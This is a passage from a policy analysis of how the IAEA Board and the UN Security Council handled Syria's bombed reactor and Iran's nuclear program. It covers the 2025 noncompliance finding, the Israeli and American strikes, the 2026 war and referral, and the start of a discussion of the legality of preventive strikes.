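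These explanations are all plausible, but if they were enough, Russia and China would also have blocked action on Syria's chemical weapons in September 2013. Instead, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up those weapons. Russia was still Assad's ally and still angry about Libya. The difference was that the chemical weapons existed, someone had just used them, and the United States was threatening to bomb Syria over them. In 2011 the reactor had already been destroyed, and no one was threatening to act over it.

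The strike probably mattered more than the veto alone would suggest. It gave Syria's allies a respectable argument against the resolution and left the sponsors with little to ask for that seemed urgent. Hibbs notes that even some of the resolution's supporters had trouble accepting the American claim that a destroyed reactor threatened world peace. Russia might well have blocked a resolution about a working reactor too, but it would have had to defend that choice to governments with far more reason to worry.

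The Russian argument was flawed, however, because a reactor nearly ready to start needs fuel, and no one outside Syria could say where the fuel was. Access to the three related locations was therefore still worth demanding in 2011, even though the reactor had been bombed.

### Where the fuel was

Assad began to give way in 2024, letting inspectors visit the three locations and take samples. At one of them, they found processed uranium particles, some of which suggested that uranium ore concentrate had been converted into uranium oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to give the IAEA unrestricted access (Kroepke, *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites*, 2025).

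On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency about another site, which it had never declared. Grossi went there in August. He said his team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium (Liechtenstein 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). The site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including some 55 tonnes in fuel rods, roughly a full load for a reactor like Yongbyon's. The metal was raw material for plutonium, though it could not be used directly in a bomb.

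Meanwhile Syrian and IAEA experts were digging up the reactor site, where they uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency judged "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The agency also identified a plant that had made the fuel, and linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities" (separating plutonium from spent fuel). The CIA had doubted in 2007 that Syria had a weapons program partly because it could not find a reprocessing facility. The new evidence weakens that doubt but doesn't settle it, because it doesn't show that such a facility was built. Grossi would say only that the reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons and that "intentions cannot be judged".

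Israel had nearly dealt with Syria's remaining nuclear material by force as well. Soon after Assad fell, it bombed the entrances to a store of the material known as "Site 99", Israeli officials told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said Israel later threatened to bomb the site again if the material stayed there or Syria tried to reach it. In the summer of 2026 Israel detected movement nearby and suspected that the new government was trying to reach the material. The Trump administration asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria in July. An American official said Israel was never on the verge of striking.

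Ynet noted that the IAEA has not said whether Site 99 is where it found the uranium. The dates fit, and if it is the same place, Israel has not got everything it wanted. The officials who spoke to Axios expected the material to leave the site by the end of the year, but Syria says it will stay in the country. Grossi leaves that decision to Syria, and his inspectors have installed cameras.

On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended the 2011 noncompliance finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The UK government (2026) told the Board that the outcome showed the system could resolve even very old cases "when States engage constructively". That is true, but resolving this case took the overthrow of the government that had built the reactor, in which the referral played no visible part. At the same meeting, Iran's mission to the UN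 in Vienna asked that Israel be held accountable for its attacks on Syria (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

The Board closed the case with some of the history still missing. Even with the site partly excavated, the agency's report called the building "very likely" a reactor (The Straits Times, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the full scope of the project and of North Korea's help remained unknown. Grossi said he had no current instructions to investigate the North Korean connection further.

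## How did air strikes come to follow the June 2025 finding against Iran within a day?

The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance on Thursday 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing less than a day later, in the early hours of Friday. The United States joined in on 22 June. In Syria, by contrast, the finding came almost four years after the strike. Israel had decided to attack Iran months before the Board's vote, so the finding did not prompt that decision. The finding also concerned something quite different from the threat that Israel said it was removing.

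(Some later news reports put the finding in June 2026. The IAEA Board's own 2026 resolution dates it to 12 June 2025.)

### The report of 31 May

In November 2024 the IAEA Board asked Grossi to report, by spring 2025 at the latest, on whether Iran had nuclear material it had never declared. He delivered the report on 31 May. It dealt mainly with four undeclared places, which Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, go through one by one:

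- **Lavisan-Shian** was once the headquarters of Iran's weapons program. In 2003 scientists there used natural uranium to make neutron sources, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb, and tested them with explosives.
- **Marivan** was an explosives range. In 2003 Iran ran four tests there of full-scale systems for compressing the core of a bomb.
- **Varamin** was a small plant for converting uranium, which Iran set up in 1997 and cleared out in 2003 or 2004.
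- **Turquzabad** was an open-air warehouse in Tehran. Iran stored equipment and material from the old program there until 2018, and the agency does not know where it went next.

Iran had also made about 10 kilograms of uranium metal in undeclared experiments at a laboratory, and the agency could not account for all of it. That much natural uranium is far too little for a bomb, but the gap matters because inspectors can't vouch for a country's accounts that they know are incomplete.

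Most of this work was more than twenty years old, but the cover-up was recent. Iran had cleaned up sites, given false explanations and torn down buildings at Marivan after the agency asked to visit. It had also obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

The agency's findings about the present were much less alarming. It had "no credible indications" of an undeclared, structured nuclear program still under way. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called this conclusion critical. Albright and colleagues think the word "structured" is misleading because Iran's weapons work carried on after 2003 in a smaller and better hidden form. Their objection is reasonable, since a search for an organized program could miss scattered research by a few scientists.

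### What the Board found

In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* on 9 June, Grossi said he could not assure the Board that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful, and he urged the United States and Iran to keep negotiating. When the Board voted on the resolution three days later, Burkina Faso, China and Russia opposed it, and Paraguay and Venezuela did not vote, AFP reported.

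The IAEA Board made three findings:

1. Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities amounted to noncompliance with its safeguards agreement.
2. The agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.
3. Grossi's inability to vouch for the program raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

The Board's second finding means only that the inspectors could not rule out that Iran had diverted material. The Board did not find that Iran had done so or that it was building a bomb. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, by contrast, argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the lack of any evidence of diversion confirmed that Iran's program was peaceful.

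The noncompliance finding also did not rest on Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, the material that worried other governments most. The Board expressed concern about it only in the preamble to its resolution. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment under safeguards. The 2015 deal did, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran stopped complying in stages between 2019 and 2021.

Outside experts had disagreed about what the Board should do. Albright and colleagues wanted it to find Iran in noncompliance and refer the case to the Security Council at once. The Arms Control Association advised against a censure while the United States and Iran were still talking. It predicted that Iran would respond by expanding its program or cooperating less, which could end the talks and raise the risk of conflict. The Board took a middle course: it made the finding but held back the referral and stressed its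 support for the talks. An American official told Axios that leaving out the referral was meant to show Iran that diplomacy was still possible (*Iran vows new nuclear steps in response to IAEA censure*).

### The inspection planned for 13 June

Iran answered the same day, much as the Arms Control Association had predicted. It announced a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" and said it would put faster centrifuges into Fordow, its enrichment plant inside a mountain.

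According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran also wrote to the agency that the new site was the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and that inspectors could examine the design information there. The agency replied the same day that it would come on 13 June, and Iran agreed. Then Israel attacked, and the agency cancelled the visit.

Iran had announced the plant in retaliation, so the offer was little sign that it had become more cooperative. The offer was also late under the IAEA's reading of the rules. In 2003 Iran accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires it to give the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. In 2021 it stopped applying that rule and went back to an older one, which normally requires the information only 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The agency holds that Iran cannot make that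 change on its own.

But inspectors would have learned from a single visit where the plant was, how far construction had got and whether it held any uranium. Five months later, the IAEA still did not know its precise location. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that was a target of the bombing, according to *IAEA besorgt über iranische Urananreicherungsanlage in Isfahan* (Murphy and Götz, 2026).

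Inspectors were also still working at the plants Iran had declared earlier. They visited Fordow on 10 June and the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz on 11 June, two days before Israel bombed it.

### Israel's attack

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* (2026) describes the Israeli campaign as the most complex and ambitious air offensive Israel has ever undertaken. Over twelve days, Israel attacked nuclear plants, missile factories, military commanders and scientists, whereas the Osirak raid had been a single attack on one site.

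Part of the attack came from inside Iran. An Israeli official told Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet for the Washington Post investigation *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had smuggled in attack drones and missile launchers. Israeli pilots had trained to hit scientists and officers in their homes in dozens of simultaneous strikes, using new software and munitions. Israeli officials said they had killed ten key scientists, which Netanyahu called the key to the operation.

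Before the fighting ended on 24 June, Israeli and American attacks hit seven declared facilities that contained nuclear material: Fordow, two enrichment plants at Natanz, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. They also hit the unfinished reactor near Arak, its heavy water plant, and centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan. They did not hit the Bushehr power plant or the research reactor in Tehran.

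Netanyahu gave his reasons in two recorded statements on the first day. PTI's *Operation against Iranian nukes was planned for April 2025 not sudden Netanyahu* (2025) reported that he said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had taken unprecedented steps in recent months to turn it into weapons. Ynetnews' *Netanyahu* quotes him saying that Iran also aimed to build 300 ballistic missiles a month, or 10,000 in three years, and that this too threatened Israel's existence. Neither article reports that he cited the Board's vote as a reason.

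### A decision made months earlier

Netanyahu said that in November 2024 he had ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear program, and that he had first set the attack for late April 2025. The work in Vienna and the preparations in Israel seem to have had little connection until the last two weeks before the strikes.

| Date | Inspections and diplomacy | Military preparations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | | Israel damages Iran's air defences; Netanyahu orders preparations for a strike |
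| November 2024 | The Board asks Grossi for a full report | Netanyahu orders the elimination of Iran's nuclear program |
| March 2025 | | Israeli officials have decided to strike by June at the latest |
| April 2025 | The United States and Iran begin talks | Israel's plans are ready; it postpones the attack |
| 31 May | Grossi delivers his report | Around now, Netanyahu sets the exact date |
| 11 June | Inspectors visit Natanz | The United States starts moving staff out of the region |
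| 12 June | The Board finds Iran in noncompliance; Iran declares the Isfahan plant | |
| 13 June | The IAEA cancels its visit to Isfahan | Israel attacks |
| 15 June | The sixth round of US–Iran talks was due in Oman | |
| 22 June | The Security Council meets | The United States attacks |

Israeli officials began serious discussions of a campaign in March 2024, according to Israel Hayom's *The Israeli Air Force's defining moment that brought Iran to its knees* (2025). Planning for the operation in its final form began only that October, an official told the same newspaper in *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025). By then Israel had crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate. The Jerusalem Post reported that the planners at one point thought they might have to tell the government they could not deliver a quick, decisive blow, but the plans were ready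 by the following April.

Shih and colleagues report that Israel expected Iran to have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of 2025, which gave Israel a deadline of June to attack. American intelligence agencies noticed the preparations and warned Washington that Israel would probably strike in the first half of the year. All of this happened before Grossi had finished his report, so the finding can't explain why Israel went to war.

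The finding might explain why Israel struck on the day it did. Netanyahu said during the war that he had settled the exact timing only two weeks earlier. The Board's meeting was already scheduled, and by 6 June Albright and colleagues knew of reports that the United States and the Europeans would seek a resolution. Israel could have picked a date just after a finding it expected, but no published account shows that it did. Israel also had other reasons to hurry. Iran might have discovered the drones and launchers hidden on its soil, and Michael Kurilla, the American general who had helped Israel plan, was about to retire.

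The talks between the United States and Iran probably affected the timing more than the Board did. Netanyahu attributed the delay in April to operational reasons. Shih and colleagues report instead that Trump had summoned Netanyahu to Washington and told him that the United States would negotiate. Trump gave Iran 60 days to make a deal, and he counted the day of Israel's attack as day 61. But Israel had chosen June as its deadline before the 60 days began.

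On 12 June an Israeli official said Israel was ready to attack if Sunday's round of talks failed, according to Iran International's *Israel ready to strike Iran if next round of talks fails* (2025). Israel attacked two days before that round was due to start. The article also cites an NBC report that Israel was more seriously considering acting alone because Washington was nearing a preliminary deal with enrichment terms Israel could not accept. Axios, however, described the talks as in danger of collapse. In either case, waiting until Sunday carried a risk for Israel, since a deal would have made an attack much harder to justify.

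Iranian officials have charged that the Board gave Israel political cover. The charge has some merit, because an attack is easier to defend when an international body has just found the target in breach of its obligations. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025) noted rumours of an imminent Israeli attack around the time of the vote, so governments could see how their finding might be used. One of the resolution's four sponsors, the United States, bombed Iran ten days later.

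Even if the vote gave Israel cover, Israel would very likely have attacked in June without the finding. It had been ready to attack in April, when there was none. The resolution that governments voted for also supported negotiations and gave Iran more time, so using the vote as cover would have gone against what the resolution asked for.

### How close was Iran to a bomb?

There was little dispute about how much enriched uranium Iran had. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The National (2025) similarly reported that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further. Netanyahu's figure of nine bombs was, if anything, low.

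The dispute was about whether Iran was turning the uranium into a weapon. In the summer of 2024, American and Israeli intelligence had both noticed Iranian scientists returning to old weapons research. Israel believed they were revisiting studies of plastic explosives, neutron radiation and a device that can set off a nuclear explosion. The Americans concluded that the work could help Iran build a crude bomb sooner if Ali Khamenei, its supreme leader, chose to build one. They did not believe he had, and they held that view until the day Israel attacked.

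Some accounts went further. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* (2025) states as fact that Israel had intercepted proof that Iran had conducted successful weapons experiments and obtained trigger components, putting it past a "point of no return". Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu on Iran's nuclear program, told Shih and colleagues that there had never been a "smoking gun" showing new progress on the banned parts of a weapon, including the trigger. Nagel's version is more believable because he supported the attack and had every reason to make the evidence sound strong.

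Israeli officials also accepted that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. One person briefed by them did not think Israel's spies had slanted their intelligence, but accused Netanyahu of "taking the inch and running a mile with it". According to Dawn, Grossi told NBC News that his agency had not identified a "systematic and structured programme" to make nuclear weapons, though he called the 60% enrichment a serious concern.

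Netanyahu himself estimated that Iran could have a weapon in a year, or perhaps within a few months. That makes the attack preventive, like the 1981 strike on Osirak, although the expected time to a weapon was much shorter.

Israel's better argument was about warning time. An Israeli official asked, "What if they break out and there is no way for us to notice?" Iran had shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021, and the agency had lost track of how many centrifuges it was making, so a secret enrichment plant was possible. Albright and colleagues estimate that even Fordow, a known plant, could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within days. The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so Iran might have enriched the material for a first bomb between two inspections.

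Iran would still have had to build the bomb. If that took months, as Netanyahu said, inspectors would probably have noticed missing uranium while there was time to act. Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence research, argued that an agreement would have left Israel with fewer unknowns than the war, in which it had already lost track of the uranium and the centrifuges.

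### The United States joins in

Israel could not reach the enrichment halls at Fordow with its own bombs, but the United States had one made for the purpose, the 30,000-pound GBU-57, which burrows into the ground before it explodes. The U.S. Army's *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site* describes 15 years of American preparation for the target, including hundreds of test shots.

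Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew from Missouri. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the first dropped two of these bombs on Fordow at about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time on 22 June, and that the bombers dropped 14 in all on Fordow and Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk cruise missiles at Isfahan. By Caine's count, as reported by Townhall, more than 125 aircraft took part, including fighters that flew ahead with decoys to draw out Iran's defences. Caine knew of no shots fired at the aircraft on the way in. NPR (2025) reported that the attack took about 25 minutes and that congressional leaders heard of it only after the aircraft had left Iran.

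The Washington Examiner's *Trump brings the 'Hammer' down on Iran* (2025) quotes Trump's announcement that the enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated". His announcement alone does not show how much the bombing achieved.

Trump ordered the U.S. attack even though his own intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran's leaders had not ordered a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had reported this in March. Trump dismissed the assessment and said that Iran was "very close" to a bomb. CIA director John Ratcliffe thought it mattered little whether Iran's leaders had given the order. He compared Iran to a football team that had gone 99 yards down the field and would obviously try to score. Ariel Levite, a former Israeli security official, called the argument "hairsplitting" because Iran was shortening the last steps to a bomb whether or not anyone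 had decided to take them.

Whether Khamenei had already ordered a bomb or was only keeping the option open matters more than Levite allows. Negotiators would have had little left to offer him if he had ordered one, but he might have traded away the option. The talks in Oman were meant to test whether he would.

### The Security Council in June 2025

The Council did not lack meetings. It held them on 13, 20 and 22 June and adopted no resolution at any of them.

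On 13 June Grossi briefed the Council at its invitation. He called for "maximum restraint" and recalled earlier IAEA resolutions that treat armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of the UN Charter. After the American attack he told the Council that there was still a path for diplomacy, and that without diplomacy the global system against the spread of nuclear weapons could "crumble and fall". He repeated this to the IAEA (2025) Board a few hours later.

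CNN's *Trump* (2025) reports that Russia's foreign ministry condemned the American strikes as a flagrant violation of international law and found it especially alarming that a permanent member of the Security Council had carried them out. Russia, China and Pakistan circulated a draft resolution calling for an immediate ceasefire.

The United States had voted to condemn the Osirak raid in 1981, but in 2025 it was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution criticizing it. The fighting stopped on 24 June, and the Security Council never voted on the draft resolution.

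## What have the Security Council and the IAEA done since the strikes on Iran?

The twelve-day war ended in June 2025 without a decision from the Security Council. Since then, the Council and the IAEA Board have dealt mostly with Iran's obligations and very little with the attacks. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, and a year later the Board referred Iran to the Council. But Russia and China reject the sanctions and have vetoed the panel of experts meant to monitor them.

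### How the sanctions came back

France, Germany and the UK restored the sanctions through snapback, a procedure in the 2015 deal that a veto can't block. In August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was failing to keep the deal. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. France, the UK or the United States could have ensured their return by vetoing that resolution, but none of them needed to, because the draft got only four votes on 19 September.

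Russia and China have never accepted the result. Kurir's *Kina poziva na unapređenje pregovora SAD i Irana* reports that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and that their snapback had legal and procedural flaws. He and his Russian colleague also point out that Resolution 2231, in which the Council had endorsed the deal, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. In their view, the Council's role in Iran's nuclear program ended on that date. Western governments reply that snapback had already revived the older sanctions resolutions and that these still bind every UN member. The dispute over whether Iran's nuclear program is still before the Council has come up at every meeting since the referral.

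### The Board keeps asking

Iran had meanwhile stopped most of its cooperation with the IAEA. On 2 July 2025 its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending that cooperation, although the agency holds that no state can suspend a safeguards agreement. On 9 September, in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared sites. An IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published in Persian, describes how the Cairo agreement failed.

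On 20 November 2025 the Board passed a resolution asking Grossi to report before each of its quarterly meetings on Iran's centrifuges and on the location, quantity and chemical form of its enriched uranium. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. Grossi could not answer the Board's questions because Iran refused to give him the information or let inspectors check it.

In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without reports and access, it could not conclude that all the declared material was still in peaceful use. Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards legally unenforceable and impossible in practice. The agency had also noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to visit, but Iran refused, saying the complex had been the target of an illegal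 attack.

The United States and Iran still held indirect talks in Geneva that February, and Grossi attended to advise on how inspectors could verify a deal.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Trump said Iran had rejected every chance to give up its nuclear ambitions and had tried to rebuild its program. Netanyahu said Iran must not be allowed to arm itself with nuclear weapons. Both leaders gave reasons for a preventive strike, as they had in 2025.

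Trump's claim about rebuilding was hard to check because inspectors had not seen the bombed sites since the previous June. He had announced that month that the enrichment sites were "obliterated", so for both claims to be true, Iran would have had to start again within eight months. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites damaged in either year, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). His statement is evidence against Trump's claim but doesn't disprove it, since inspectors were still shut out and satellite images don't show work underground. The truck traffic at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan is also inconclusive, because Iran could have been doing new construction, sealing the tunnels or moving what was inside.

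The IAEA halted its inspections when the bombing began. Satellite images from March and April showed damage at several nuclear sites. The agency reported that an attack on 29 March had severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab, near Arak, which the attackers had already hit in 2025. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and such reactors are well suited to making plutonium, so the attackers were also targeting the plutonium route to a bomb.

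In Resolution 2817, the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on neighbouring states, which followed the first strikes, but did not condemn the United States or Israel for starting the war. Russia and China could have vetoed the resolution but chose not to.

Iran's neighbours had good reason to complain. Bahrain's ambassador told the Council in September that Iran had aimed missiles and drones at civilians, energy facilities and other infrastructure in his country and others in the region, The National reported. But no resolution against the states that had started the war could pass, because the United States could veto it, as in 2025.

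### Why the referral took fifteen months

On 10 June 2026, in the fourth month of the war, the Board passed another resolution on Iran. It demanded access to the sites and an account of the enriched uranium but again did not make a referral, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

The resolution also repeated the Board's June 2025 finding about old, undeclared material and added a complaint that Iran was withholding the information and access inspectors needed to verify its declared material. Inspectors were still visiting the declared enrichment plants days before Israel first bombed them. Iran can hardly blame the attacks for its silence about the old material, but it has a much better case for blaming them for the problems with verifying its declared material.

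On 17 June, a week after the Board met, Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding. They agreed that a final deal would settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, for example by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 19 July that the United States had stopped carrying out all its commitments and that Iran was taking countermeasures.

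The IAEA reported on 1 September that Iran still refused to engage with it. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 for the referral, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against it (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). The resolution received four more votes in favour than the June 2025 finding, although some of the Board's members had changed in between. It instructed Grossi to send the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly, and again supported a diplomatic solution.

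The sponsors say members delayed the referral to give Iran time to change course, and the timing supports this explanation. A referral in June 2025 could have upset the talks in Oman, and a later one could have upset the Cairo agreement that autumn, the Geneva talks in February 2026, or the contacts that produced the memorandum in June. By September 2026 the memorandum had collapsed, leaving much less diplomacy to protect.

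Two other considerations probably mattered. Until October 2025, the European governments had a stronger tool than a referral, because snapback could restore sanctions despite a Russian or Chinese veto. Once they had used it, a referral could add little and was more useful as a threat, since Russia and China were almost certain to block any follow-up.

The Board sent Iran's case to the Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not comply. Russia and China had the same veto power then, but they voted for those resolutions.

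### The same vote with opposite results

The Council met on 10 September, the day after the referral. The sponsors wanted it to start enforcing the old sanctions, which in their view snapback had already restored, so they did not need to ask for new ones.

In 2006 the Council had set up the 1737 Committee for this purpose, named after the resolution that created it. A panel of experts was supposed to help by investigating violations. The committee lapsed after the 2015 deal and formally came back with the sanctions, but a year later it still had no chair and the panel had no experts. The Council normally fills such posts by consensus, so Russia and China could keep them empty without casting a veto.

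Sarah MacIntosh, the British ambassador, urged the Council to appoint a chair and experts promptly. She said every UN member had to apply the sanctions, including the arms embargo. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, replied that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances".

The panel's mandate was due to run out on 26 September. On 17 September the United States put forward a draft resolution to extend it, by one year according to Kenyon's *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026). Russia objected to holding the meeting because it considered the item closed. Eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Kenyon notes that Russia had vetoed the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

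When the Council next took up the case, on 27 October, Russia asked for a vote on whether to hold the meeting. The vote was again 11 in favour and two against, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). This time the majority prevailed because adopting an agenda is a procedural matter and cannot be vetoed, unlike the substantive September vote on extending a panel's mandate.

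| Date | Body | Question | For / against / abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Security Council | Keep the old sanctions lifted? | 4 / 9 / 2 | Failed; too few votes |
| 9 September 2026 | IAEA Board | Refer Iran to the Council? | 23 / 3 / 8 | Passed; no member has a veto |
| 17 September 2026 | Security Council | Extend the experts' mandate? | 11 / 2 / 2 | Failed; Russia and China vetoed it |
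| 27 October 2026 | Security Council | Hold the meeting on Iran? | 11 / 2 / 2 | Passed; procedural, so no veto |

Western governments can put Iran on the Council's agenda whenever they find nine votes, but they cannot get the Council to act. Russia and China cannot formally lift the sanctions, because the United States, the UK or France would veto the resolution. In practice, each government decides for itself whether to treat the sanctions as in force. The September veto removed the people who would have reported on who was breaking the sanctions, but it left that situation unchanged.

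### What each side argues

The Western sponsors base their case on Iran's safeguards agreement, which remains in force whatever has happened to Iran. After the referral, the American ambassador to the IAEA, speaking for all four sponsors, said the referral was needed to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". In November they warned that the whole system of nuclear monitoring would suffer if states could choose which obligations to fulfil, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Grossi agrees with them on the law, and wrote to Iran in October that it could not suspend its agreement under any circumstances.

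Russia and China argue that the West caused the crisis. Fu told the Council that its root was the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal, and that the strikes were the direct reason inspectors could not work. Nebenzya said much the same on 27 October and accused Western governments of using the Council and the IAEA to pressure Iran politically, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026). He added that Iran was still letting inspectors into undamaged sites, although by then the only one they could visit was the Bushehr power plant. Fu did say that Iran must keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons.

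Russia, China and Iran also claimed in a joint statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". This is the weakest part of their case, since the Statute requires the Board to report any noncompliance it finds. If anything, the legal problem is that the Board waited so long. Their complaint about the strikes is much stronger, because most of what inspectors can no longer verify was under safeguards when the bombing began.

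Iran accuses the Council of double standards. El Balad reported in Arabic that on 27 October Iran's representative condemned the Council's "unjustified inaction" over attacks by two nuclear-armed states, one of them a permanent member. He said attackers had struck Iran's safeguarded sites as many as 11 times, in violation of Resolution 487, which the Council passed after the Osirak raid. He also asked why governments worried about proliferation ignored Israel, which he said had 200 nuclear warheads and no IAEA safeguards.

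Resolution 487 supports much of this, since in it the Council called on Israel to stop such attacks and to open its own facilities to inspectors. Israel did neither, and the Council has never passed a resolution condemning Israel for bombing Iran's inspected plants. The comparison applies less exactly to the United States, which was not the target of the 1981 resolution. The charge also doesn't answer the Board's original finding, because a government can be treated unfairly and still owe inspectors an explanation for uranium it never declared.

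Iran makes a similar complaint about the IAEA. Its mission in Vienna mocked the Western position as "bombing safeguarded facilities means protecting them", according to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. In 1981 the Board condemned Israel by name within five days of its strike on Iraq's reactor. Grossi has told the present Board that such attacks are unlawful, but he has not condemned the United States or Israel for them. Iran's mission also accuses Washington of saving Israel from full suspension in 1981 by threatening the IAEA's budget, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

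Western governments are right that Iran is still bound by its safeguards agreement, and Iran is right that its attackers have faced no penalty. The Council could in principle have demanded inspections and condemned the strikes in a single resolution, but neither camp would have accepted the part directed against its own side.

### The position at the end of November 2026

At the Security Council in October, Grossi suggested returning to the Cairo agreement to deal with the practical problems at the damaged sites, and said the IAEA was willing to consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security. On 18 November, he told the Board at its last quarterly meeting of the year that he still could not confirm that Iran's program was peaceful. He asked Iran for "gradual, technical steps" towards letting inspectors return, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information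 on nuclear material* (2026).

The day after Grossi spoke, the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" and called on it to let inspectors back in (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). News reports of the meeting mention no new resolution. Some fighting continued, and on 17 November US aircraft struck a missile launch site on Iran's Qeshm Island, an American official told JNS.

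Iranian officials keep saying that inspections can resume, but they have named different conditions:

- On 24 September, Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.
- On 15 November, the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's other conditions had been met.
- On 18 November, Iran, Russia and China called for an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats and "credible assurances" that neither would recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*.
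- On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

The IAEA could meet only one of these conditions, Eslami's, by itself. The others depend mainly on the United States and Israel, and the Security Council cannot compel the United States to meet them.

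## Are preventive strikes on nuclear sites lawful?

Most international lawyers think preventive strikes on nuclear sites are unlawful. The Security Council did not authorize the attacks on Iraq, Syria or Iran, so under the UN Charter each was lawful only as self-defence. Whether an attack qualifies as self-defence depends largely on how early a state may defend itself.

### How early may a state act?

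Article 51 allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state has to wait until an attack has happened or begun. The International Court of Justice took this view in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986, according to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*. But the Court said it was not deciding what a state may do about an imminent attack.

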